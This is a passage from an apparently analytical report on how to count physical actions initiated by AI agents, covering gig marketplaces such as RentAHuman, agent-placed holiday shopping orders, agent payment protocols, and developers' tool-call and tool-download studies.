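### Registered workers and finished jobs

The most prominent number on RentAHuman is the number of people for hire. On 3 December 2026, the homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. This measures the supply of workers, or at least of people curious enough to sign up. It may well include people whom agents can't hire, such as JURIST's commentator, an Iranian lawyer who registered mostly out of curiosity and learned from the site that jobs weren't available in his country. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reported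 that only 13% of early users had connected a crypto wallet to receive payment.

Sign-ups seem to follow publicity more than work. Wilkins, in *Jobless Men Keep Going*, recorded a rise from 73,000 users to 377,000 in less than a week in February. By March, Becher put the number of workers at more than 590,000. The total has since grown by about a third, and it could keep growing even if agents stopped posting jobs, because people seldom delete old profiles. Its one use in forecasting is to suggest that a shortage of registered workers isn't limiting agents' hiring, at least for simple jobs in large cities.

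The advertised number of "bounties" is closer to what a forecaster wants, but it probably counts openings for workers rather than separate jobs. Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents* reported 11,367 in February. The number was 12,049 on 20 February and about 11,300 in March.

Completed jobs would be an even better measure, but there is very little data on them. Tani told Becher in March that more than 5,500 jobs had been fulfilled. She didn't say how many were physical or how many came from agents. The December homepage gives no figure for completed jobs.

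The February listings suggest a much smaller number. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 listings (97.4%) were filled or partly filled, which can't be right because 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 is evidently the number of places filled, since they later write that 194 of them were in just nine listings. The fill rate is therefore 2.4% (295 of 12,049 places). The paper's table gives 0.8%, perhaps because it leaves out the 194 places in the partly filled listings. The number of applications also differs, from 50,953 in the text to 29,953 in the table. These rates need to be recalculated from the original records before anyone reuses them.

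Tani's figure of 5,500 is almost 19 times the 295 filled places from three weeks earlier. Deleted listings, direct bookings and new business could explain some of the gap, but outsiders cannot check this. Individual accounts make a high completion rate hard to believe. Rogers tried for two days and found no paid work, and Gadget Review describes a $40 job to collect a parcel in San Francisco that had 30 applicants but was still not done two days later.

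A count of accepted jobs misses work done by applicants who are never accepted. A member of Mehta and Deshkumar's team applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. That task was digital, but the same thing could happen with a physical task, such as photographing a shopfront.

Revenue can't replace a count of jobs. Liteplo's profile on Y Combinator's site lists $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. RentAHuman takes a cut of each payout, but Becher notes that it also sells workers a verified account for $9.99 a month. About 2,000 subscriptions would bring in $20,000 a month even if no agent hired anyone.

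### Rival marketplaces

RentAHuman's many imitators have added almost nothing to the count so far. YeckehZaare also searched Human Pages, which had one listing, and GoHireHumans, which had none. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

Many of these services are for digital rather than physical work. Human Pages mainly advertises digital jobs such as testing apps, and Y Combinator's *Humwork* connects agents with human experts online. NeedHuman provides a person to accept terms of service and create accounts, and its developer says this person is "basically me in the beginning". Human For AI's *humanforai*, a free pilot, does include errands, and Rent Human Japan's *rentahuman-jp-mcp* is only for physical tasks in Japan. These two are worth checking every few months.

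Loopuman, which claims to have workers in more than 30 countries, is unusual because outsiders can read some of its feedback on a public blockchain without the company's help. Quicknode's *Loopuman* page shows 1,348 pieces of feedback, but its scoring system excludes 1,281 of them. Only 62 have a task-completion tag, and the tag doesn't distinguish a physical errand from a judgement about a piece of text.

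Adding up tasks across marketplaces could also count the same job twice. Drio's *MCP server that dispatches physical-world tasks to humans through a unified API* describes a tool that accepts a RentAHuman key, so a job sent through it could appear both in the tool's records and on RentAHuman.

### Ordinary gig platforms

Agents can hire people through marketplaces that weren't built for agents. The introduction to Decoder's *Taskrabbit CEO Ania Smith isn’t afraid of AI robots replacing human labor* mentions that Google has demonstrated one of its agents using Taskrabbit's ordinary website. A booking made this way has no MCP prefix or agent label, and there is usually no public listing for a researcher to collect. An outside observer would therefore record no agent hires on such a platform, however many there were.

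Platforms can count these tasks more accurately, and Uber has published a figure. *The AI Agents Can't Find Anyone to Help Yet* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that AI agents ordered about 500 of the 320 million trips Uber's ride and food-delivery drivers made in the week of Halloween 2026, or one in 640,000. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports similarly negligible use at DoorDash and Airbnb.

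The 500 trips are a tiny share of Uber's business, but they are a large count of agent-initiated physical actions. YeckehZaare's data had accumulated only 54 physical requests with an agent label over four months, about a ninth as many, and each of the 500 was a trip that a driver actually made. The dates and the methods of identifying agents differ, but a forecaster with limited time would probably learn more from a weekly figure from Uber than from another close reading of RentAHuman.

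Uber's figure could still be too low, because an agent that uses a customer's own login is much harder to spot than one that arrives through a connection built for agents. Company bans on agents could make this worse. Dellinger reports that in November United Airlines announced a ban on agents making bookings for customers. If gig platforms did the same, people who still wanted to use agents would have a reason to hide them, and the number of identified agent bookings could fall while the real number rose.

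## Counting purchases and deliveries ordered by agents

Shops and payment firms publish far more figures about AI than gig platforms do, but few of those figures count orders that an agent placed. Published figures for Black Friday week 2026 included a near doubling of AI visits to US shops, a forecast that AI would drive about a fifth of the world's online spending, and a count of one order in 6,150 (0.016%) placed by agents. These can all be true because they measure visits, spending and orders respectively.

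### Visits, influence and orders

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to shops from AI services rose 91% on Cyber Monday compared with a year earlier, and that these visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did. It defines AI traffic as consumers clicking on a link, such as when someone asks a chatbot about coffee grinders and clicks through to a shop. Because a person clicked the link and normally also paid, these figures don't measure what agents ordered.

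The growth rate of visits from chatbots also depends on the day. In November 2025, Reuters' *AI helps drive record $11.8 billion in Black Friday online spending* (2025) reported a rise of 805%. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) gave Adobe's early-season figure as more than 150%. Visits are still rising, but the percentage is lower because the base is much larger.

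AI-influenced orders are purchases in which AI played any part, whoever placed them. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion (21%) of $357 billion in global Cyber Week spending, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). A year earlier, Salesforce projected that "intelligent agents" would drive 22% of global orders. That figure may include orders that people placed themselves, because the company also uses "agent" for a retailer's own shopping assistant. In Salesforce's account of Cyber Week 2025, one Salesforce customer describes its "shopper agent" as a way to offer a personalised shopping experience.

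Of these measures, only agent-placed orders belong in a count of agents' actions. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders that an agent completes for a shopper, from finding the product to paying for it. Forter screens online merchants' orders for fraud, so it sees orders from both agents and people.

Some firms instead use "AI traffic" to mean visits by the agents themselves. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a fourfold rise in a month on one retail software platform. Visits can far outnumber purchases, because an agent might compare grinders at thirty shops and buy from one. HUMAN Security reported that 86.6% of agent traffic in August 2025 went to product and search pages, and that checkout was rare. Counts of agent visits also need to exclude other AI software that visits shops. Akamai, which carries web traffic for retailers, separates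 agents from the crawlers that collect training data and from programs that fetch pages for search.

Suppose a chain of shops takes 615,000 orders in a week. AI recommended a product or answered a question in 130,000 of them, or 21%. That count is 1,300 times the number of orders placed by agents, which was 100, or one in 6,150, and it includes those 100. Adobe's 91% can't be compared with either share because it measures growth in AI visits, which could have nearly doubled from 1% of all visits or from 10%.

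Surveys make AI's role look even larger because they count people rather than purchases. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation survey in which 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping. Someone who asks a chatbot about one present out of twenty counts the same as someone who uses it for all twenty. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

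Retailers can't easily connect these measures. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* found that 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but that none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently trace an AI-driven visit to a purchase. Merchants' estimates of their AI-influenced sales therefore rely partly on guesswork.

### Large multiples of small numbers

Growth figures for agents' purchases are very large, mainly because the starting points were very low. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that spending through agents on Stripe reached 115 times its 1 September level, at an annual rate of more than $1 billion. A billion dollars a year is about $2.7 million a day, and a 115th of that is about $24,000, so agents were probably spending only tens of thousands of dollars a day through Stripe on 1 September.

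| Reported rise | What rose | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | People's visits from AI services (Adobe) | Cyber Monday 2025 |
| 4 times | Visits by shopping agents (Lagonsin) | A month earlier |
| 16 times | Agent-placed orders (Forter) | First week of September 2026 |
| 115 times | Spending by agents (FinWave Japan) | 1 September 2026 |
| 197 times | Agent-placed orders (Forter) | Peak season 2025 |

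The two Forter rows describe the same orders. The larger number comes from choosing an earlier baseline, when hardly any agent could check out.

*美国黑五消费* (25号观察, 2026), a Chinese business commentary, argues that low bases, new products and wider monitoring all inflate these multiples, and that agents' share of transactions is the number to watch. But that share can stay below 0.1% for a long time while the number of agents' orders doubles every month.

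### Where "one in 6,150" comes from

The figure appears in the summary of Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. Forter is a plausible primary source, because its network records orders from both agents and people. But the headline figures on Forter's page are growth multiples and average order values, not a share of all orders, so the attribution is unconfirmed.

Forter's other numbers allow a rough estimate of how many orders the figure would represent. The firm approved $9.9 billion of orders from 26 to 30 November, and the average direct purchase was $98, which implies about 101 million orders. One in 6,150 of those would be about 16,400 agent-placed orders. If Forter's 197-fold rise compares periods of equal length, there were only about 80 such orders in the same stretch of 2025, a base so small that almost any product launch could produce a large multiple.

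Stripe's figures give a similar rate. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), relaying a *New York Times* report, says that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe handled $40 billion in total payments over the same weekend in 2025, which would put agents' share at one dollar in 2,000. Forter's average agent order was $218, about 2.2 times the average direct purchase, so agents' share of the number of orders would be smaller, about one in 4,400. If Stripe's total had grown to roughly $55 billion this year, agents' share of orders would be one in 6,150. This calculation mixes two companies' customers and can't show where Manic's figure came from, but it suggests that Manic's figure is the right order of magnitude.

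25号观察 gives a rival estimate that is about 25 times higher. Alongside Forter's data, it puts agents' share at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. These percentages imply that agents' average order is half the overall average, but the same article reports averages of about $217 for agents and $98 for ordinary shoppers. At those averages, 0.4% of transactions would make up nearly 0.9% of value. The percentages probably cover a different set of merchants or use a different definition of an agent's transaction.

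Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing firm Accenture Song, said that agents made less than 1% of US Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). This looser figure is compatible with both estimates, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

Munday expected agents to make more payments than people, and smaller ones. In shopping, agents have so far placed fewer and larger orders than people, perhaps because people delegate purchases that take hours of comparison and buy basics such as paper towels themselves. Agents' share of shopping is therefore higher by value than by number of orders, though that could reverse if they start reordering household basics.

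Forter's sample includes only merchants that use its screening, and they may not resemble retail as a whole. Its method is known only in outline. According to E-Commerce Times, the firm uses AI models to distinguish types of agent and separately identifies browsing that began with a chatbot. Anyone building a series on these data should ask for the detector's error rates, a list of changes to it, and the number of orders behind each multiple.

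Forecasters should also check what "agentic" meant in older releases. eCommerceNews reports that Forter used "agentic commerce" for both transactions and traffic, including traffic from automated tools that look for weaknesses to exploit. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, Forter announced an 18,510% rise in agentic traffic in a single day. That figure measures activity on merchants' sites, so it doesn't belong in the same series as counts of orders.

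### How an order comes to carry an agent's mark

Payment firms can label payments made by agents. The customer registers a card for use by an agent, and the card network issues a substitute number, or token, that only that agent may use. The agent gives the shop this token at checkout, and the shop's payment processor passes it to the network. The network looks up the real card, approves or refuses the payment, and records that it came from an agent. Mastercard's tokens work roughly this way, and Visa has a similar programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce.

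Signed requests mark the visit instead. The agent's developer creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Each time the agent asks a shop for a web page, its software uses the secret key to sign parts of the request and the time. The shop checks the signature with the published key. If it matches, the request came from that developer's agent and nobody has altered the signed parts. Forter names two such schemes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare supports. To count purchases, the shop also has to copy the mark from its web log into the order record. Otherwise it will know that an agent visited but not what it bought.

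When an agent buys through a checkout protocol, such as the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) or Google's equivalent, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), it sends the order through a connection that the shop opened for agents. The shop can record that channel and so identify the order as an agent's.

An agent that uses an ordinary browser can leave none of these marks. Suppose the office manager's agent opens the coffee shop's website in her browser, where she is already logged in. It puts two kilos of beans in the basket, selects her saved card and presses "buy". The shop's server receives requests from a familiar browser and a known customer. The payment processor receives her usual card details, and her bank sees a purchase from a shop she often uses. None of these firms has a record field that distinguishes this order from one she placed herself.

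Of the agent-placed orders Forter detected in the week of 23 November, 80% went through shops' own pages. The true share is probably higher, since the orders it missed are likely to have gone the same way. Agents also rarely identify themselves. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions seen by the security firm Arkose Labs between July and September disclosed no verified identity. Those sessions include logins and registrations on banking, gaming and travel sites, so the figure is not a rate for purchases.

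Where there's no mark, firms have to infer from behaviour that they are dealing with an agent. *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026) describes a service that combines the two approaches. The credit-data firm Experian checks agents' credentials, and the security firm DataDome monitors what each session does. DataDome says it reads a session in under two milliseconds. Speed matters to a shop deciding whether to let an order through, but someone counting orders afterwards would wait longer for a more accurate answer.

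Agent-placed orders shifted from protocols to shops' own pages within a single season. In the week of 7 September, protocols carried 85% of the agent-placed orders that Forter detected, and shops' own pages carried the other 15%. By late November, the protocols' share had fallen to 20%. Counting only protocol orders would have understated the growth in agent purchasing, because those orders rose a little less than fourfold while the total rose sixteenfold.

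### Checkout inside ChatGPT

The main cause of the shift was Muse, a personal agent that Meta introduced in September 2026. In the week Forter first detected Muse, agents placed 229% more orders than a month earlier. By late November, Muse was placing more than half of all agent orders.

| Agent | Share of orders, 1 September to 29 November | Share of orders, 23 to 29 November | How it checks out |
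|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 47% | 53% | Shop's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 15% | 19% | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 25% | 18% | Protocol (ACP) |
| Instinct | 8% | 6% | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 3% | 2% | Shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | 2% | Protocol (UCP) |

OpenAI had a year's start, having added checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025 so that shoppers could buy from some merchants without leaving the conversation. Forter's figures suggest that ChatGPT's orders have since grown but its share of agents' orders has fallen. ChatGPT placed at most 85% of agents' orders in early September 2026, because all protocols together accounted for that share. If it later placed 18% of a total sixteen times as large, its orders at least tripled in under three months. A forecaster who tracked only ChatGPT's checkout would have seen that growth but missed most of the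 increase in agents' orders.

Protocol agents can buy only from shops that support their protocol, whereas Muse can try any shop with a website. OpenAI also has an agent that clicks through shops' pages, which placed 2% of orders. Forter lists that agent separately, so a comparison of companies should add OpenAI's two rows together.

These shares cover only Forter's merchants. A protocol agent could have a low share if the shops that accept it use another firm's fraud checks. The ranking is also new. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" in the *New York Times* interview that Landymore quotes. FinWave Japan reports that 41% of people who bought through agents on Stripe over the Black Friday weekend were doing so for the first time. Some may have tried it just once to get a discount, so December's repeat purchases will be more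 informative than November's record.

### Payments between programs

Besides buying from shops, agents make small, frequent payments to other software. Visa calls these payments "micro commerce" and distinguishes them from purchases an agent makes for a person. The largest such system with published figures is x402, which Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed and the Linux Foundation now runs.

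The name comes from 402, a code that the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s to mean "Payment Required". A program requests something from a server, such as a weather forecast, and the server returns the code and a price. The program sends the money, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the server delivers the forecast. This avoids the fixed fee on a card payment, which could exceed the price of the forecast.

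*Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*, a joint report by Visa and the data firm Artemis, examines the public record of these payments. x402 carried about $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments between its launch in May 2025 and 21 April 2026. The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, carried about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 payments during its first few weeks.

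Both totals exclude the wash and test activity that Artemis identified. Wash activity means paying yourself, for instance by sending money back and forth between two of your own accounts to make a service look busy. This is cheap when each payment costs a fraction of a cent to process. According to Visa's summary, the unadjusted totals are higher, but the figures are left to the full report. An indicator should include both adjusted and unadjusted totals every time, because the adjusted total depends on rules for spotting self-payment, and a change in those rules could be mistaken for a change in the market.

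Visa's summary also describes the average payment on both systems as "a fraction of a cent", which is wrong or at least loosely worded. Visa's own totals give averages of about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for the Machine Payments Protocol. The typical payment could still be a fraction of a cent if a minority of larger payments raised the average, but confirming that would require the distribution of payment sizes.

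x402 payments are nearly irrelevant to a count of physical actions, because most of them buy data or computing, which nobody has to pack or carry. Ordinary scripts can also pay through x402. Yet if agents' activity were measured by number of payments, x402 payments would far outnumber all others. Agents spent more money through Stripe in the four days starting on Black Friday than x402 carried in its first eleven months.

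### From orders to deliveries

Agents order travel as well as goods. In early and mid-November, flights, accommodation and other travel made up more than 40% of agents' spending on Stripe, according to FinWave Japan. Retail made up 63% on Black Friday, about half over the weekend and 52% on Cyber Monday. A series based on total spending would therefore mix plane tickets with parcels in proportions that change from week to week.

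These shares allow a rough estimate of physical orders. If retail made up about 55% of the $20 million, agents spent about $11 million on retail over the four days. At Forter's average of $249 per agent order for physical goods, that would be about 44,000 orders. The true number could easily be half or several times as large, because some retail spending goes on gift cards and downloads, the average comes from a different company's customers, and Stripe's total leaves out purchases that agents made with an ordinary saved card. The estimate is about ninety times the 500 trips that agents booked through Uber in Halloween week, which makes shopping the largest source of agent-initiated physical actions with any published figures.

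Meals are harder to count. Forter gives an average of $119 for agents' food-delivery orders but not the number of orders, and the average may reflect a few office lunches rather than many dinners. Uber's 500 trips combine rides with deliveries, and DoorDash describes its agent orders as negligible without giving a number.

Grocery orders and parcel deliveries are even harder to count. Forter's industry categories are travel, physical goods, digital goods and food delivery, so a weekly grocery order is counted with televisions and shoes. A courier booking has no obvious category, since the agent is buying a service. A grocer or courier with its own programmatic channel could supply the missing counts from its order system, as long as it reported orders rather than items.

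None of the holiday totals measures how many orders arrived. Forter's $9.9 billion and Stripe's $20 million both belong at the accepted stage. Forter's figure is the value of orders it approved, and a shop can still cancel an approved order when stock runs out. Stripe's was published by 1 December, before many of the parcels had been delivered and well before most people return unwanted presents.

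Later corrections should treat cancellations and returns differently. If a shop cancels an order before dispatch, the order stays in the accepted count but is not added to the performed count. If the customer sends the goods back, the delivery still happened and should stay in the performed count, even though the shop's net sales from the order fall to zero. The return journey is a second physical action, which counts only if an agent arranged it.

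Suppose agents place 100 orders that shops accept. The shops cancel eight before dispatch and deliver the other 92. Customers return 15, and agents book the courier for five of those returns. The count is 100 accepted purchases, 92 deliveries and five agent-initiated returns. A sales report that subtracts cancellations and refunds would show 77 orders.

Protocol orders are the easiest to follow through to delivery, because the shop sends updates when it ships, delivers or refunds them. For the four-fifths of agent orders that go through ordinary web pages, the shop has the same delivery records but often can't tell which orders agents placed. A fraud-prevention firm that flagged an order as an agent's could pass the flag back to the shop, which could then match the order to the courier's scan.

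## Using developers' tool-call logs and tool downloads

Developers' tool-call logs and public software registries could give forecasters earlier information than shops' order records. The developer of an agent's model has a record of an order request before the shop receives it, and a registry may list the ordering tool months before anyone uses it. But these sources help only if forecasters can identify which calls and tools involve physical actions. Two published studies show how far this is possible, although neither was designed to count physical actions. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls to learn how much risk and independence they involved, and Stein collected 177,436 MCP tools to learn what agents had the means to do.

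### How Anthropic scored its tool calls

Anthropic randomly sampled calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The researchers couldn't read the calls because of privacy rules, so Claude read each one along with the instructions and conversation before it. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score means that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions. The company then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

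Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field, including e-commerce, made up more than a few per cent. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. This is an upper limit, because in checks Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled calls as having involvement when they had none. For example, a call can contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating that person's message.

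About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, but this figure doesn't measure how many had physical effects. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is digital. An order for coffee might count as reversible because the buyer can usually cancel it for a while, yet it normally leads to a physical delivery.

A few of the groups Anthropic describes involve the physical world. In one, agents moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. This group had an average risk score of 4.8, among the highest in the study, and an autonomy score of 2.9. In another, with a risk score of 3.6, agents responded to fire emergencies and gave out safety information, possibly only through text. Agents also booked restaurants, with autonomy scores of 3 to 4. The laboratory work belongs in the separate tally for machines, and most restaurant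 bookings commit nobody to specific work, so none of these groups adds anything definite to a count of purchases, deliveries and hired jobs.

Such errands may have been in the sample without appearing in the results. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, and errands for one office's shelf would not meet the minimum. A random sample is also a poor way to find rare events. If one call in 100,000 placed an order for goods, a sample of a million would contain about ten, and chance alone could make the count five or eighteen. A developer who wanted to count errands would have to search all its calls.

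### Why the developer can't count errands

*Deeper Dive* (Moore, 2026) distinguishes between requesting a tool, executing it successfully and using the result correctly, which people tend to conflate. Anthropic can observe the request, but its only evidence of successful execution is the text that the customer's software returns to the model.

A company testing a purchasing agent can connect it to a program that answers every order with "accepted" and an invented order number. The developer's log would look the same as for a real purchase. Similarly, the sodium containers could have been in a real laboratory or part of a test of whether Claude handles dangerous chemicals carefully. Anthropic suspects that many of its riskiest calls came from tests. Simulated calls are probably more common among dangerous physical actions than in ordinary coding, since testers seek out dangerous situations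 and few real customers let an agent handle sodium.

Anthropic can't reliably link an agent's separate requests into one errand, so it might also count a repeated attempt as a second order, or grade an order as instructed because a sub-agent's request omits the manager's original request. The company can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software.

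Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, so long coding jobs also reduce the share of short tasks in the sample. Suppose 1,000 offices each have an agent order coffee, which takes four calls, and 1,000 programmers each have an agent repair a program, which takes 200. Coffee orders are half of the tasks but only 2% of the calls. If the coding jobs then become twice as long, coffee orders fall to 1% of the calls, even though the number of orders hasn't changed.

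OpenAI's figures have a similar bias. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that Codex, its agent for coding and other work, produced 64% of the text that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, partly because agents' tasks are longer. A small share of users can also dominate a measure of volume. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the top 1% of daily users inside the company regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running several agents at once.

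A developer could reduce this bias by sampling customers first and then a fixed number of calls from each. Outsiders could measure how much the sampling method matters using *AgentLogs* (2026), an open dataset of 28.5 million tool calls from agents on GitHub. The calls are grouped into whole sessions, including failed ones, so a researcher could draw one sample by call and another by session, then compare them. But the dataset can't provide examples of errands, because nearly all its sessions come from a single coding agent.

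Even a perfect count from Anthropic would cover few of the purchases that agents make. Forter's breakdown of agents' orders in autumn 2026 lists six agents, none of them Anthropic products, and Meta's and OpenAI's agents placed about three-quarters of the orders. Some of the other agents might run on Claude, but most of the relevant logs belong to companies that haven't published a study comparable to Anthropic's.

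### What agents can do and what people let them do

Anthropic concluded that people were giving agents less freedom than the models could handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Its evidence comes from Claude Code, whose longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so something besides the models' ability was probably driving it.

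Anthropic compares these longest stretches, using a figure of about 42 minutes, with an estimate from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly concedes, because a fast model could finish five hours of human work in 40 minutes. The approval settings are better evidence. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Claude Code asks for approval every time by default, so some users may just have been slow to change the setting.

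Product design matters too. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared conversations with Sonnet models in different products. On a five-point scale, Claude had 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in the company's chat and office products. People who wanted a blog post typically went back and forth 13 times in those products but gave Claude Code a single instruction.

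The number of physical actions agents take could therefore rise sharply even if the models don't improve. For example, this could happen if a payment firm raised its spending limit for agents, or if RentAHuman stopped sending standard accounts to a payment page that a person has to complete. A much better model might also place no more orders than the last one if people still insist on approving each purchase. Anyone who counts these actions should therefore also keep a dated list of changes to approval rules and spending limits.

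People may struggle to keep approving everything their agents do. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical staff at the company would need half their working week to read all that their agents produce. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026, for Reuters). Users are already delegating larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a human expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

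Almost all this evidence comes from coding and office work, where people can test the result and often undo it. A physical action, such as having a sofa delivered, is harder to undo. The same user might let an agent edit files unsupervised for a year before letting it spend £200, so the trend in coding is a poor guide to how soon people will let agents run errands.

### Newer releases from developers

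AI developers have published more usage data since February, but mostly about conversations and coding. *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a report based on 15 million conversations with Google's AI products. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to study how people direct a coding agent. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who aren't software developers. This broader user base is a reason to expect a wider range of tasks, but it doesn't show that any of them are physical.

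Anthropic acknowledges in its June report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The company now sorts conversations by their main output, such as a document, an explanation or a piece of code. This works less well for errands, because an agent that books a courier may leave only a short confirmation in the conversation.

The report's sampling method is more useful for this purpose. Anthropic used to study one week at a time but now samples conversations every day. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A count of agents' purchases would similarly peak before Christmas, and a forecaster comparing a week in December with one in February could mistake the season for a trend.

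### How Stein counted tools

Stein's data comes from an earlier stage, when someone publishes a tool for agents to use. He searched GitHub for projects described as MCP servers that had at least one star, the site's equivalent of a "like". He added servers from Smithery, a large public directory, and checked the result against two well-known lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. He then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read each project's description, remove projects that weren't working servers or didn't list their tools, and extract the tools from the rest. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

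The method misses private tools, which may include the ones that large companies rely on most. Its dates are also approximate, because Stein read the older servers' descriptions once, in October 2025, and dated every tool by the day its server first appeared. A shopping server that opened in January 2025 and added a checkout in August would appear to have had one since January.

To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads on two registries that programmers use to install software. He could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. An agent that installs a shopping tool once and places 500 orders adds one download, while a programmer who sets up ten fresh virtual machines may add ten without ordering anything. The counts also exclude servers that run on the provider's computers and the ready-made connections in products such as Claude's chat app, because neither needs a download.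 Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

He also had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. If a shop's server has tools to search for products, check prices and place orders, each download counts as one use of each. But an agent might search thirty times and order once, or never order, so the assumption would exaggerate the share of tool use that is ordering.

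Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On one registry, the 13 most popular accounted for 79.3% of all downloads. If the classifier put just one of those in the wrong category, the error could be larger than the combined downloads of every shop and courier server in the data.

### What "action" covers

Claude sorted each tool into perception (gathering information), reasoning or action. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% of downloads (24% in the institute's summary of Stein's work) to 65%. Most of the growth came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer.

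In this study, an action is anything that directly changes something outside the model, such as saving a file. Software and IT tools received 90% of the downloads, so most actions are probably code edits, commands and browser clicks. The classifier's instructions divide actions into seven categories, and the table's last column suggests where the errands in a count of physical actions would fall.

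| Category | What it covers | Likely errands |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Logins, digital wallets | None, though many errands need a login first |
| Computer use | Browser and desktop control | Coffee bought through a shop's ordinary web page |
| Code execution | Running programs, changing files | None |
| Software extensions | Calendars, social media, outside services | Coffee or a courier ordered through an API |
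| Physical extensions | Robots, laboratory equipment | Machine actions, for the separate tally |
| Human interaction | Phone calls, messages | Phoning a shop, or messaging a worker about a shelf |
| Agent interaction | Work passed to other agents | An order handed to a specialist buying agent |

The two categories that sound most relevant, physical extensions and human interaction, would therefore miss most of the errands. Purchases and deliveries would mostly be among the software extensions, alongside tools that post on social media. The physical extensions category would help anyone tracking robots and laboratory equipment. The human interaction category would show how many tools let agents contact people directly, which matters for hired work and for Stein's worry about flooded emergency lines, but it would also include every tool that sends a chat message.

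Stein checked the classifier against 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning, who labelled samples of tools or servers without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on whether the label should be perception, reasoning or action. When they agreed on that, they also agreed on the narrower category 85% of the time, so both labels matched for about 69% of tools. This is enough agreement to establish a rise from 27% to 65%. The check provides little evidence about rare categories, because a random sample of 100 tools would contain few that control robots or place orders.

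Stein also separately classifies tools by type of work, which comes closer to identifying tools for errands. This classification puts 1,358 tools, or 0.8%, under transport and logistics, and their servers received less than 1% of downloads. Some of these tools may only track parcels or plan routes. A person could read all 1,358 descriptions in a few days and mark the tools that can book a delivery. Repeating this every quarter would show how the supply of delivery tools changes over time.

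Browser-control tools are harder to classify because the same tool can test a website or buy a sofa, and download data don't distinguish between these uses. Stein expects tool counts to reveal less about particular industries as these general tools spread. He suggests also monitoring published "skills", which are written instructions for doing a particular job with general tools. A skill called "reorder office supplies" would indicate a purpose that can't be inferred from a browser tool's download. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users already use skills, though many of those skills may be private.

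### Payment tools and the Bank of England

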